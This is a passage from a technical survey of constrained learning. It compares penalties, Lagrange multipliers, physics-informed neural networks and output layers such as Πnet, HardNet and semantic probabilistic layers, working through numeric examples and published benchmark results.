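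None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the 70% target. Weights up to 1 left the average at 54% or lower. A weight of 2.15 raised it to 75%, with 74% accuracy, and larger weights raised it to between 89% and 99.5%, but accuracy fell to about 50%. The multiplier method reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. It failed with the five smallest step sizes, including zero, which keeps the multiplier from changing. With the smallest non-zero step size, the multiplier had reached only 0.20 after 10,000 steps, while it settled at 1.83 in the successful runs.

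The gap between 84% and 74% overstates the advantage, because the less accurate model had overshot the target. The successful multiplier, 1.83, also lies between two neighbouring values in the sweep, 1 and 2.15, so a finer sweep might well find a fixed weight that works, as the paper acknowledges. The test therefore shows only that fixed weights are harder to tune, unlike the cosine example, where tuning can be futile.

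A second test counted the training runs needed to find a workable weight for a digit classifier that keeps at most 50% of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs, each with a weight between the best two so far, left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was accepted as close enough. The search took seven full training runs, whereas a multiplier can reach the target in one. Accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9% in all seven, so the only visible drawback was the extra computing time.

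Each run with a multiplier takes slightly longer. The median time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) in the first task and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) in the second. With five runs of each, these differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

### When a fixed weight is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons to use fixed penalties. They accept penalties for preferences, which often have no natural threshold, so a hard limit would be arbitrary. Fixed weights need no new software, and in many applications a little tuning produces an acceptable compromise. For requirements, however, they want a stated limit. If a fairness gap must be zero but is only penalized, it can grow when someone lowers the penalty's weight, and that change looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision that others can check and contest.

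Ramirez and colleagues also concede weaknesses in the multiplier method itself. Training usually estimates g(θ) from a small random batch of examples, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal and may fluctuate instead of settling. If the constraint is impossible to satisfy, the multiplier grows without limit, although the engineer can at least see the problem. They reply that a fixed penalty leaves the problem just as noisy and moves the difficulty into the choice of weight. They are right about the noise, but a fixed weight cannot oscillate, and they acknowledge that constrained training still lacks a method that works across many tasks without tuning, as the Adam optimiser does for ordinary training. Researchers nevertheless use multipliers widely, including in reinforcement learning, language-model training and power-flow prediction. If the constraint has a simple structure, Ramirez and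 colleagues advise building it into the model instead.

### From the training data to new data

Like a fixed penalty, a multiplier responds only to violations in the training data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out what theory can guarantee beyond them. Under their definition, a learning procedure succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model it returns has three properties on new data from the same source:

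- Its average loss is within ε of the best achievable under the constraints.
- It exceeds the limit of each average constraint by at most ε.
- It satisfies each pointwise constraint on all but a fraction ε of cases.

They proved that a procedure that solves the constrained problem on the training data succeeds if the number of examples N for the loss and for each constraint satisfies

N ≥ C (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

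Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The formula has the same form as the classical one for learning without constraints, so constraints do not fundamentally increase the number of examples needed. Halving the margin ε takes about four times as many examples.

For a large neural network, d is so large that the formula rarely gives a useful number. Testing the finished model on fresh data is more practical. If the constrained quantity lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 15,000 fresh examples are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the true average exceeds the measured one by at most 0.01.

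The first theorem assumes that training solves the constrained problem, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore proved a second theorem for multipliers. It requires losses that are convex in the model's outputs, a network flexible enough to come close to any function in a larger class, and at least one model that satisfies the constraints by some margin. The network's limited flexibility then adds a fixed error to the loss, which is larger when the multipliers are larger. The convergence guarantee also requires the algorithm to minimise the penalised loss almost completely before each multiplier update. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro instead updated the multipliers after every pass through the data, which takes much less computation but isn't covered by the guarantee.

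One of those experiments used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. An unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of test records when the recorded gender was reversed. Chamon and Ribeiro then required nearly equal outputs for both versions of each record, with a separate multiplier for every training example. The new network changed its prediction for less than 1% of test records. The multipliers also showed where the constraint was hardest to satisfy. Among the fifth of people with the largest multipliers, non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were overrepresented.

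Later work has examined problems that are not convex. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves a guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian that bounds both the loss and the constraint violations on new data. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that multipliers may guarantee only that the constraints hold on average over several models. In the cosine example, x = 0 and x = π/2 tie for the lowest penalised value at a multiplier of 1. Picking each half the time makes the average of sin x exactly 0.5, but π/2 alone breaks the limit. For this reason, some earlier methods return a random mixture of models rather than one model. For kernel methods, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, Rahimi and colleagues define a number that measures the gap between the average and a single model. If it is zero, enough data brings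 a single model as close as desired to satisfying the constraints. Otherwise, a violation of up to that size may remain however much data there is.

### Physics as a penalty

The best-known use of fixed weights is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), whose penalty is a differential equation. Such an equation relates a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. The convection equation, for example, describes a pattern u that travels along a line at speed β:

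∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as u = sin x, the solution is u = sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted by βt.

A PINN takes a position x and a time t as inputs and outputs an estimate û of the solution. The software that computes gradients for training can also compute the derivatives of û with respect to x and t. Substituting them into the left-hand side of the equation gives the residual, which is zero wherever û obeys the equation. The loss is

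mean of (û − sin x)² at t = 0 + w × mean of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² at sampled points + boundary term

The sampled points, called collocation points, are scattered over the whole region of space and time. The boundary term makes the two ends of the line match. The method is appealing largely because training requires no examples of the solution beyond the starting pattern.

The residual is a soft constraint, and the loss covers it only at the sampled points. A solution with a low residual can also be inaccurate. For example, a constant û has a residual of exactly zero, so the loss penalizes it only for not matching the starting pattern. Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025) note in *DAE-HardNet* that training can lower the residual of some equations by making all the derivatives small, which flattens the solution.

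### The failures of 2021 and their cause

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested PINNs on problems with known solutions. On the convection equation, a network with four layers of 50 units did well at low speeds, but its relative error reached almost 100% when the speed, β, was above 10. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged at least ten runs for each setting. On a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that spreads as it reacts, the error reached 93%.

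Changing the weight w altered the error but did not fix the problem. A high weight made the loss harder to minimise, and a low weight produced solutions that did not satisfy the equation. This failure has a different cause from the one in the cosine example. The true solution makes every term of the PINN loss zero, so it minimises the total for any positive weight, and the weight affects only whether gradient descent finds it.

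Two remedies supported this diagnosis because each reduced errors without changing the network, in many cases by a factor of 10 to 100. In the first, Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the network on a low-speed version of the problem, then raised the speed in small steps, starting each step from the parameters learned in the previous one. In the second, they divided time into short segments and solved them in order, using the end of each segment as the start of the next. They concluded that the physics penalty had made the loss surface so rugged that the optimiser got stuck.

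Four years later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, traced the same failures to rounding. Deep learning software normally uses 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a relative change much smaller than 10⁻⁷. The usual optimiser for PINNs, L-BFGS, stops when its steps become smaller than 10⁻⁷. With 32-bit numbers, small but useful steps round to zero, so the optimiser stops too early. Runs from all 2,000 random starting points they tried on the convection problem failed in this way. When they resumed a stalled run with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell slightly and the error fell steeply, with no loss barrier along the way.

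The table compares the errors of a plain PINN with the errors after each remedy. Krishnapriyan and colleagues report root-mean-square errors, and Xu, Liu and colleagues report mean absolute errors, both relative to the size of the true solution.

| Problem | Plain PINN | With remedy | Remedy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% | Raise speed gradually | Krishnapriyan and colleagues |
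| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% | Raise speed gradually | Krishnapriyan and colleagues |
| Reaction-diffusion, slow spreading | 51% | 1.2% | Short time segments | Krishnapriyan and colleagues |
| Reaction-diffusion, fast spreading | 96% | 1.7% | Short time segments | Krishnapriyan and colleagues |
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% | 64-bit numbers | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 64-bit numbers | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
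| Wave | 27% | 0.8% | 64-bit numbers | Xu, Liu and colleagues |
| Allen-Cahn (moving boundaries between two phases) | 97% | 1.6% | 64-bit numbers | Xu, Liu and colleagues |

On convection, the stalled networks had a loss of only 0.013 but an error of 69%, so a user who watched only the loss could have thought that training had succeeded. Several specialised architectures that had seemed to solve the problem failed again on convection when Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced the precision slightly. Their evidence comes from four standard problems in one space dimension, so it does not show that rounding explains every PINN failure. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (Duvigneau, 2026) still lists slow convergence, low accuracy and sensitivity to settings among the reported difficulties.

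Other researchers have replaced the fixed weights. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) constrains the equation's residual under the worst-case distribution of sample points, so a region with a large residual counts even when the average is low. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) avoids balancing the terms by adding a projection layer that enforces algebraic equations exactly.

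### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

Even when a PINN finds the right solution, a conventional numerical method may be a better way to find it. Engineers have used such methods to solve differential equations for decades. The finite element method, for example, divides a region into small pieces and solves a simple approximation on each. A fair test of a learned solver therefore compares it with a good conventional one.

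Many speed comparisons between learned and standard solvers have been unfair. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. They counted a comparison as fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. The standard solver also had to be efficient for the problem. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these conditions. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers, which outperformed the learned solver in seven.

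The 79% figure covers learned solvers other than PINNs. Most of the solvers it covers learn from solutions that a conventional solver has already computed. McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out because researchers already knew that standard solvers beat them on forward problems, in which the equation and the starting conditions are fully known and only the solution is unknown. They write that PINNs are slower by orders of magnitude on such problems.

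Work from 2026 has not changed this conclusion. *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a review of PINNs in engineering, finds that conventional solvers are more accurate and need much less computation on forward problems with simple shapes and linear physics. *Beyond PINNs* (2026) combines a neural network with finite elements and obtains a more compact solution than finite elements of comparable size, but the finite element method alone is still considerably faster. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a benchmark of eleven PINN variants on eighteen tasks and found that eight different variants came first on at least one task, so an engineer cannot rely on any one variant to do well on a new equation.

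### Where the physics penalty has been useful

PINNs have produced new results where precision mattered more than speed. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for unstable solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The slightest disturbance destroys such solutions, so ordinary step-by-step simulation has great difficulty finding them. They built known symmetries and the behaviour at infinity into the network and enforced the equation itself with a penalty. They replaced ordinary gradient descent with a Gauss-Newton optimiser, which uses the squared form of the loss to choose better steps. The largest residual fell to about 10⁻¹³ for two solutions, near the limit of 64-bit arithmetic and accurate enough to support a computer-assisted proof. They also found several new families of unstable solutions. They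 state that they did not use PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and they claim no gain in speed.

PINNs can also fill gaps in measurements. Cameras that track particles in a wind tunnel record the air's velocity but not its pressure. In *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network*, Toma, Ganapathisubramani and Symon (2026) first trained a PINN on a simulation of the flow around a wing section that needs little computation, then continued training on a sample of real measurements. This PINN matched the full set of velocity measurements significantly better than one trained on the experimental data alone, and it also predicted the pressure. Conventional methods can fill such gaps too, and Huang and colleagues argue that a PINN result of this kind is weaker evidence without a comparison to those methods.

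With real measurements, the choice of weight is again a trade-off, because measurements contain noise and turbulence models are approximate, so no solution makes every term of the loss zero. Toma and colleagues describe an earlier study of flow over a ramp that had plentiful measurements. Its predictions improved when the researchers sharply reduced the influence of the physics term.

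## Output layers that enforce equations and inequalities

Penalties and multipliers only discourage violations, whereas an output layer corrects the network's raw output before anyone uses it. In the three-generator example, the raw output (50, 40, 25) totals 115 megawatts, so the layer has to remove 15 to reach the required 100. Methods differ in how they divide this reduction among the generators, how long they take to run and which constraints they can handle.

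### Computing some outputs from the others

In the simplest method, completion, the network predicts only the first two outputs and the layer computes the third as p₃ = 100 − p₁ − p₂. If the network predicts 50 and 40 megawatts, the third generator gets 10. The total is 100 megawatts whatever the network's parameters are. If a problem has d outputs and m independent linear equations, the network predicts d − m outputs and the layer solves the equations for the rest.

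All the prediction error ends up in the computed outputs. If the network predicted 70 and 40 megawatts for the first two generators, the third would have to produce −10 megawatts. Inequalities therefore need separate treatment.

DC3 (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, adds gradient steps that reduce violations of the inequalities. These steps change only the outputs that the network predicts. The layer recomputes the rest from the equations after each step, so the equations continue to hold. Suppose three generators must produce 100 megawatts in total, and the first has a cap of 40 megawatts. Starting from (50, 40, 10), gradient descent on the squared excess with a step size of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining excess per step. After ten steps, the default number in DC3, the outputs are about (41.07, 40, 18.93), which still total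 100 megawatts but leave the first generator 1.07 megawatts over its cap.

### Projecting onto the nearest feasible point

Projection returns the feasible point with the smallest squared distance from the raw output, weighting all outputs equally. If the total is the only constraint, it takes 5 megawatts from each generator and returns (45, 35, 20). If the first generator is also capped at 40 megawatts, it returns (40, 37.5, 22.5), reducing the first generator to its cap and splitting the remaining cut equally between the other two.

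Applying the two rules one after the other does not give this answer, because clipping the first value of (45, 35, 20) to 40 reduces the total from 100 to 95. Finding the nearest point that satisfies several linear constraints, called projection, is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem with a squared objective. OptNet (Amos and Kolter, 2017) made a general quadratic program into a network layer. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster layer that handles only projections.

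Πnet splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto. The first set holds the equations, and projecting onto it takes a matrix multiplication. The second holds limits on single numbers, which only require clipping. A limit on a combination of outputs needs an extra variable. If the first two generators share a cable with a capacity of 70, for example, the layer adds a variable a, puts the equation a = p₁ + p₂ in the first set and the limit a ≤ 70 in the second.

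The layer then alternates between the sets with the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. With y as the raw output and s as a running point, each iteration computes

z ← the point nearest to s that satisfies the equations

t ← clip[(2z − s + 2σy) / (1 + 2σ)]

s ← s + ω(t − z)

The settings σ and ω affect the speed. The term with y in the second line pulls the result towards the raw output, so that the process ends at the nearest feasible point and not just at any feasible point. (Extra variables have no raw value, so for them the layer clips 2z − s.) The layer's output is the last z. With σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and s starting at the raw output, the generator example gives these values:

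| Iteration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 41.67 | 36.67 | 21.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 40.56 | 37.22 | 22.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 40.19 | 37.41 | 22.41 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 40 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 100, apart from rounding, because z always satisfies the equations. Each iteration cuts the excess over the cap to a third, so it is below 0.001 after nine iterations but never reaches zero. So only the equations are strictly hard constraints in Πnet, while the inequalities hold to a tolerance that depends on the number of iterations. The error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration when the constraints are linear, as they are here, but with curved convex sets a tenfold gain in accuracy can take ten times as many iterations.

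An engineer can also run more iterations when using the model than when training it. Grontas and colleagues found that this reduced constraint violations without making the solutions worse.

### Training through a projection

To train the network, the software needs to know how the projected output changes when the raw output changes. It could store every iteration and apply the chain rule to each, but that takes a lot of memory and computation. Πnet instead uses the implicit function theorem, which needs only the end point. When the iterations have converged, s no longer changes, so s = Φ(s, y), where Φ stands for one full iteration. Differentiating both sides gives a linear system for the unknown derivative ds/dy:

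(I − ∂Φ/∂s) ds/dy = ∂Φ/∂y

In the generator example, the first component at the end point satisfies s₁ = (s₁ + y₂ + y₃ + 20)/3, so s₁ = 42.5. Differentiating with respect to y₂ gives s₁′ = (s₁′ + 1)/3, so s₁′ = 0.5. This calculation uses no earlier iterations. For large problems, Πnet solves the system approximately, in at most 25 steps by default, each requiring about as much computation as one forward iteration.

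Projection removes part of the gradient. If all three raw outputs rise by 1 megawatt, the projection onto the total is still (45, 35, 20), so the loss does not change. In the backward pass, the layer subtracts the gradient's average from each component, so a gradient of (3, 0, 0) at the layer's output reaches the network as (2, −1, −1). The subtracted part is perpendicular to the plane of outputs that add up to the required total. Losing it does little harm when the constraint is an equation, because the projected output must stay on that plane anyway.

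Inequalities can cause more trouble. Suppose the first generator should produce 30 megawatts but its projected output is at the cap of 40. Small changes to the raw outputs leave it at 40, so this error produces no gradient. The raw value would have to fall from 50 to 42.5 before the projected value responded, and only other training examples can lower it that far. Each additional active limit removes another direction from the gradient, and at a corner of the feasible set the gradient is zero.

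*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proposes a layer without this defect. It starts from an anchor, a fixed point inside the feasible set, and draws a ray from there through the raw output. Let q be the point where the ray leaves the feasible set, or the raw output itself if that is feasible. The layer returns

anchor + r × (q − anchor)

where r rises towards 1 as the raw output moves away from the anchor. Different raw outputs always give different results, so the gradient never vanishes completely in any direction, though it becomes very small far outside the feasible set. The layer can only approach the boundary, which is a drawback if the best answer lies there. It also moves outputs that were already feasible, so it is unsuitable as a late addition to a trained model.

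In a test on portfolios of 11 assets with a cap of 25% on each, the soft-radial layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for nearest-point projection. Each inference took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for projection. In a test on sending taxis to 150 city zones, the soft-radial layer served 84% of demand, compared with 72% for projection. RAYEN, an older layer, also loses gradient because it moves infeasible outputs along the same rays to the boundary, yet it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 and served 84% of demand. Gradient loss alone therefore does not explain projection's poor results.

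Adding the projection only after training can give worse results than including it in training. Grontas and colleagues trained one network with the projection layer and another with penalties, then added the projection to the second. After about 8 seconds of training each, the first network's solutions were on average 0.2% worse than the optimum and the second's were 2.2% worse. Further training did not improve the second network. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, when the correction was added only after training, a robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

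### Πnet compared with DC3 and a general solver layer

Grontas and colleagues trained networks to solve families of optimisation problems. They used the objective as the loss, so training needed no solved examples. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. The main tests used a non-convex objective with linear constraints. A solution counted as good enough if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5% of the value found by IPOPT, a conventional solver.

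Πnet met both thresholds on the vast majority of test problems. DC3 missed them by wide margins on the large problems. Its training had diverged on those problems with the default settings, and the researchers got it to work by reducing the step size of the correction to 10⁻⁸. Steps that small may correct very little, so the result is stronger evidence that DC3 is hard to tune at this scale than that it cannot perform better.

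The general solver layer from the JAXopt software package computed the same projection on the same graphics processor. It did better than DC3 but clearly worse than Πnet, and training it on the large problems took about 14 hours. To save time, the researchers trained it for 12 passes through the data instead of the 50 used for Πnet, which may explain some of the difference in quality. They also compared Πnet with cvxpylayers, another general layer, on the small problems, using 25 passes for both. Training took about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers and 28 seconds with Πnet on an ordinary processor, or 4 seconds on a graphics processor.

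The table gives the median time to solve one problem and a batch of 1,024 problems after training.

| Method | Small, one | Small, 1,024 | Large, one | Large, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 25 ms |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 280 ms |
| JAXopt layer | 13 ms | 137 ms | 58 ms | 19 s |
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |

The batch figures overstate the learned methods' advantage. IPOPT took roughly a thousand times as long for the batch as for one problem, which suggests that it solved the problems one by one, while the networks processed them in parallel. The other methods' errors were also measured against IPOPT's solutions. On small problems with a convex objective, a conventional solver set up for repeated use took 0.6 milliseconds per problem, while Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds. The learned method is faster when problems are large, have a difficult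 objective or arrive in big batches.

Πnet's running time also depends on which part of the constraints changes between inputs. If only the demand changes, the layer can prepare its matrices once and reuse them. If the coefficients in the equations change, it must prepare the matrices again for each input, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables instead of the square.

### Closed-form corrections

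HardNet, which Min and Azizan introduced in 2024, corrects linear violations with one formula and no iterations:

corrected output = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹r

Each row of A contains the coefficients of one constraint, and r lists how much y violates each constraint, with zero for any that already holds. For the generators, the rows are (1, 1, 1) for the total and (1, 0, 0) for the first generator's cap. The raw output (50, 40, 25) is 15 over the total and 10 over the cap, so r = (15, 10) and (AAᵀ)⁻¹r = (2.5, 7.5). The formula subtracts 2.5 from every generator's output and another 7.5 from the first, which gives (40, 37.5, 22.5), the same result as projection.

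Projection and HardNet can give different results when some constraints already hold. Projection changes (35, 40, 40) to (30, 35, 35) by subtracting 5 from each generator's output. HardNet returns (35, 32.5, 32.5) because its formula leaves the value of every satisfied constraint unchanged, here the first generator's output. This is so that repairing one constraint cannot violate another.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the constraints are independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one constraint. Constraining the total output of three generators and capping each one imposes four constraints on three outputs, so HardNet's guarantee does not cover even this small system.

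CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes the restriction by trying subsets of the constraints. For each subset, it finds a point that meets those constraints with equality. If more than one point does, a second trained network determines where on the edge or face the point should lie. CAffNet then discards any point that violates another constraint and returns the remaining candidate nearest to the raw output. If the feasible set is not empty, at least one candidate always remains, because a set bounded by linear constraints has a corner, edge or face that one of the subsets describes.

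The number of constraint subsets CAffNet must try can grow exponentially. A test problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations has 1,023 subsets to try if each equation counts as two inequalities. On 1,000 such problems, CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds, compared with 1.76 milliseconds for HardNet and 25.7 seconds for IPOPT. HardNet violated almost all the equations because the problem had more constraints than outputs, though its largest violation averaged only 0.014 over five runs. CAffNet had no measurable violations. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer subsets took 714 milliseconds and gave equally good solutions. CAffNet's output can still jump when two candidates are equally near, which is a drawback for control.

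### Curved and either-or constraints

Projection layers such as Πnet need a convex feasible set, in which the straight line between any two feasible points stays feasible. Grontas and colleagues planned paths for up to 15 vehicles with limits on speed and acceleration, but left out collision avoidance because it makes the feasible set non-convex. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths runs through the obstacle.

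HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues, extends HardNet to curved constraints. It replaces each constraint with its tangent at the current point, corrects the output and repeats. Suppose an output v must satisfy v² ≤ 9 but starts at 4. Then v² exceeds the limit by 7 and its slope is 8, so the first step subtracts 7/8, giving 3.125. The second gives 3.0025. With several constraints, HardNet's corrections leave the values of satisfied constraints unchanged, which can prevent the output from reaching the feasible set. HardNet++ replaces AAᵀ with AAᵀ + εI, where A now contains the constraints' slopes and ε is a small positive number. This damping shortens the steps and lets them change the values of satisfied constraints slightly.

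Goertzen and colleagues proved that the squared violation shrinks by a constant factor per step if the constraints are smooth enough, ε is large enough and the slope of the violation is nonzero at infeasible points. The last condition fails, for example, at the centre of a round obstacle, where the slope is zero and the correction does not move the point.

Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on a simulated robot that had to plan ten moves around an elliptical obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 iterations, the largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, and the largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.006. DC3 had no error in the equations, since it uses completion, but its largest obstacle violation was 0.066. The objective value, which the planner tries to minimize, was higher than a conventional solver's by an average of 1.4% with HardNet++,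 13.6% with DC3 and 24.8% with a penalty. Goertzen and colleagues do not report how long the 500 iterations took.

Either-or rules split the feasible set into separate pieces. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) gives the example of an output between 0 and 10 that must be at most 3 or at least 7. If the network predicts 4.5, the nearest feasible value is 3. A convex solver cannot work with the two pieces directly, and replacing them with the smallest convex set that contains both would allow 4.5, because that set is the whole range from 0 to 10.

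They solve this by adding a second coordinate, the distance moved, before making the set convex. The lowest point of the left piece is then (3, 1.5), and that of the right piece is (7, 2.5). Filling the gap between the pieces adds only points on or above the line that joins these two corners. The lowest point of the filled set is still (3, 1.5), so a linear program that minimises the distance returns 3.

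This method works only if the solver returns a corner. If the network predicted 5, the corners at 3 and 7 would both be at distance 2, and every point on the line between them would tie, including the forbidden value 5. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, always returns a corner. The output also jumps at a tie, here from 3 to 7 as the prediction passes 5, so Pal and Li train with gradients from a smoothed version of the problem.

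When several either-or rules apply at once, the layer has to account for every combination of their options. Pal and Li tested it on a simulated cooling system with seven rules. In hot weather, for example, one rule required the chiller to run at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more. The layer took 28.6 milliseconds per sample. A faster version that makes each rule convex separately took 25.0 milliseconds but does not guarantee compliance. Without a layer, the network took less than a microsecond, but it had only two hidden layers of eight units, and the layer would add proportionally less time to a larger network. In a separate set of timings in the paper, the layer took 7 to 13 milliseconds with up to five active rules and 0.92 seconds with ten.

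The full layer satisfied every rule in the cooling test, even under unusually hot and busy conditions, and predicted more accurately than networks trained with or without a penalty. Results on real data were less clear. When used to classify blood cells from gene activity, the layer raised the macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over cell types) from 0.23 to 0.33 with 12 labelled cells, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.67 with 469. Neither difference is much larger than the variation between the three runs.

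### What each guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that a feasible point exists for each input. If demand is 100 megawatts and each of three generators is capped at 30, no feasible point exists. Πnet would still return three numbers that add up to 100, with at least one generator over its cap. CAffNet would have no valid candidate, and HardNet++ could not reduce the violation to zero. DisjunctiveNet returns the raw output unchanged when there is no feasible point, for example because two active rules conflict. An operator therefore needs to check separately that the final output is feasible.

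The methods also have conditions of their own:

| Method | Constraints it accepts | What it guarantees | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Equations | Exact compliance | The equations determine the remaining outputs |
| DC3 | Equations and inequalities | Exact equations; inequalities only in the limit, with proof for linear constraints | Enough well-sized correction steps |
| Πnet | Convex | Exact equations; inequalities to a chosen tolerance | Enough iterations; for curved sets, a point strictly inside the limits |
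| Soft-radial layer | Convex | Exact compliance | A known anchor inside the set |
| HardNet | Linear | Exact compliance | Independent constraints, no more than there are outputs |
| CAffNet | Linear | Exact compliance | Time to try the subsets |
| HardNet++ | Smooth, including curved | Compliance to a chosen tolerance | Enough damping and iterations; no infeasible point where the slope of the violation vanishes |
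| DisjunctiveNet | Either-or combinations of linear constraints | Exact compliance | Bounded outputs; a solver that returns a corner; all combinations considered |

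## Output layers that enforce logical rules, and the cost of counting

A layer that corrects megawatts can shift each number slightly, but a lamp is either on or off. For logical rules, a layer can instead redistribute probability among whole combinations of labels. If its two outputs are independent, the detector that gives red 0.8 and green 0.6 assigns these probabilities to the four combinations:

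| Combination | Raw probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.32 | 0.615 |
| Green only | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.154 |

The layer sets the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.52. It then predicts the most probable combination, which is red alone. It cannot predict both lamps, whatever the network's parameters, so the rule is a hard constraint.

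### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turned this idea into a general output layer. For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's raw probability for the combination, c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it does not, and Z is the sum of q × c over all combinations, which is 0.52 in the example. c can depend on x, so the rules may change with the input.

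Training minimises the negative logarithm of p for the correct combination. If the light is red, the loss is −ln 0.615, or about 0.49. This equals the cross-entropy of 1.14 minus the semantic loss of 0.65, whereas a penalty adds the two. The other detector, with red at 0.4 and green at 0.2, has a loss of 1.06 under the layer, so training now favours the detector that predicted both lamps were lit. Once the layer removes the forbidden combination, that detector gives the right answer, while the other still predicts that no lamp is lit. Training does not discourage forbidden combinations in the raw output, so the layer has to stay in place when the network is in use.

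Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test with paths on a 4-by-4 grid. With semantic loss, 75.2% of the predicted paths were valid and 28.5% were completely correct, compared with 100% and 37.6% with the layer. In a harder task, a network had to mark the lowest-weight route between opposite corners of a 12-by-12 grid on maps from the game Warcraft II. It found the exact route in 55.0% of cases without rules, 59.4% with semantic loss and 78.2% with the layer. The share of correct individual labels fell from 97.7% to 96.3%, which can happen even as exact matches rise because a valid detour gets many labels wrong, while a broken route missing one cell gets almost all of them right.

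### Why listing the combinations fails

With 40 yes-or-no outputs, the sum Z runs over about a trillion combinations, and the layer needs it for every training example. Computing such a sum is called weighted model counting, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies a logical formula. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for this problem. It is #P-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

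MultiplexNet, an earlier layer that guarantees its outputs satisfy the rules, requires the rules to be written as a list of alternatives. The rule "not both lamps" is easy to write that way, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that their path-finding rules would need trillions of entries.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

#P-hardness concerns the worst case, and many useful formulas have a structure that makes counting cheap. For example, "not both" is equivalent to "red and not green, or not red". Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, without listing the combinations.

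This replacement is valid only for formulas in which the two sides of every "or" exclude each other, so that no combination counts twice, and the parts of every "and" share no labels, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. "Not red, or not green" expresses the same rule, but its sides overlap, so the replacement would give 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which counts "neither" twice.

Before training, a program called a knowledge compiler rewrites the formula once in this form, as a circuit of sums and products. At each training step, the software feeds the network's current probabilities into the circuit, works upwards to the total, then backwards to find the gradient. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

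A circuit can be far smaller than the list of combinations it covers. Suppose 40 lamps stand in a row and no two neighbours may be lit together. About 268 million combinations are permitted, but the circuit needs only two running totals: the probability that the lamps so far obey the rule and the latest one is off, and the same with the latest one on. If the next lamp is lit with probability p, the new totals are

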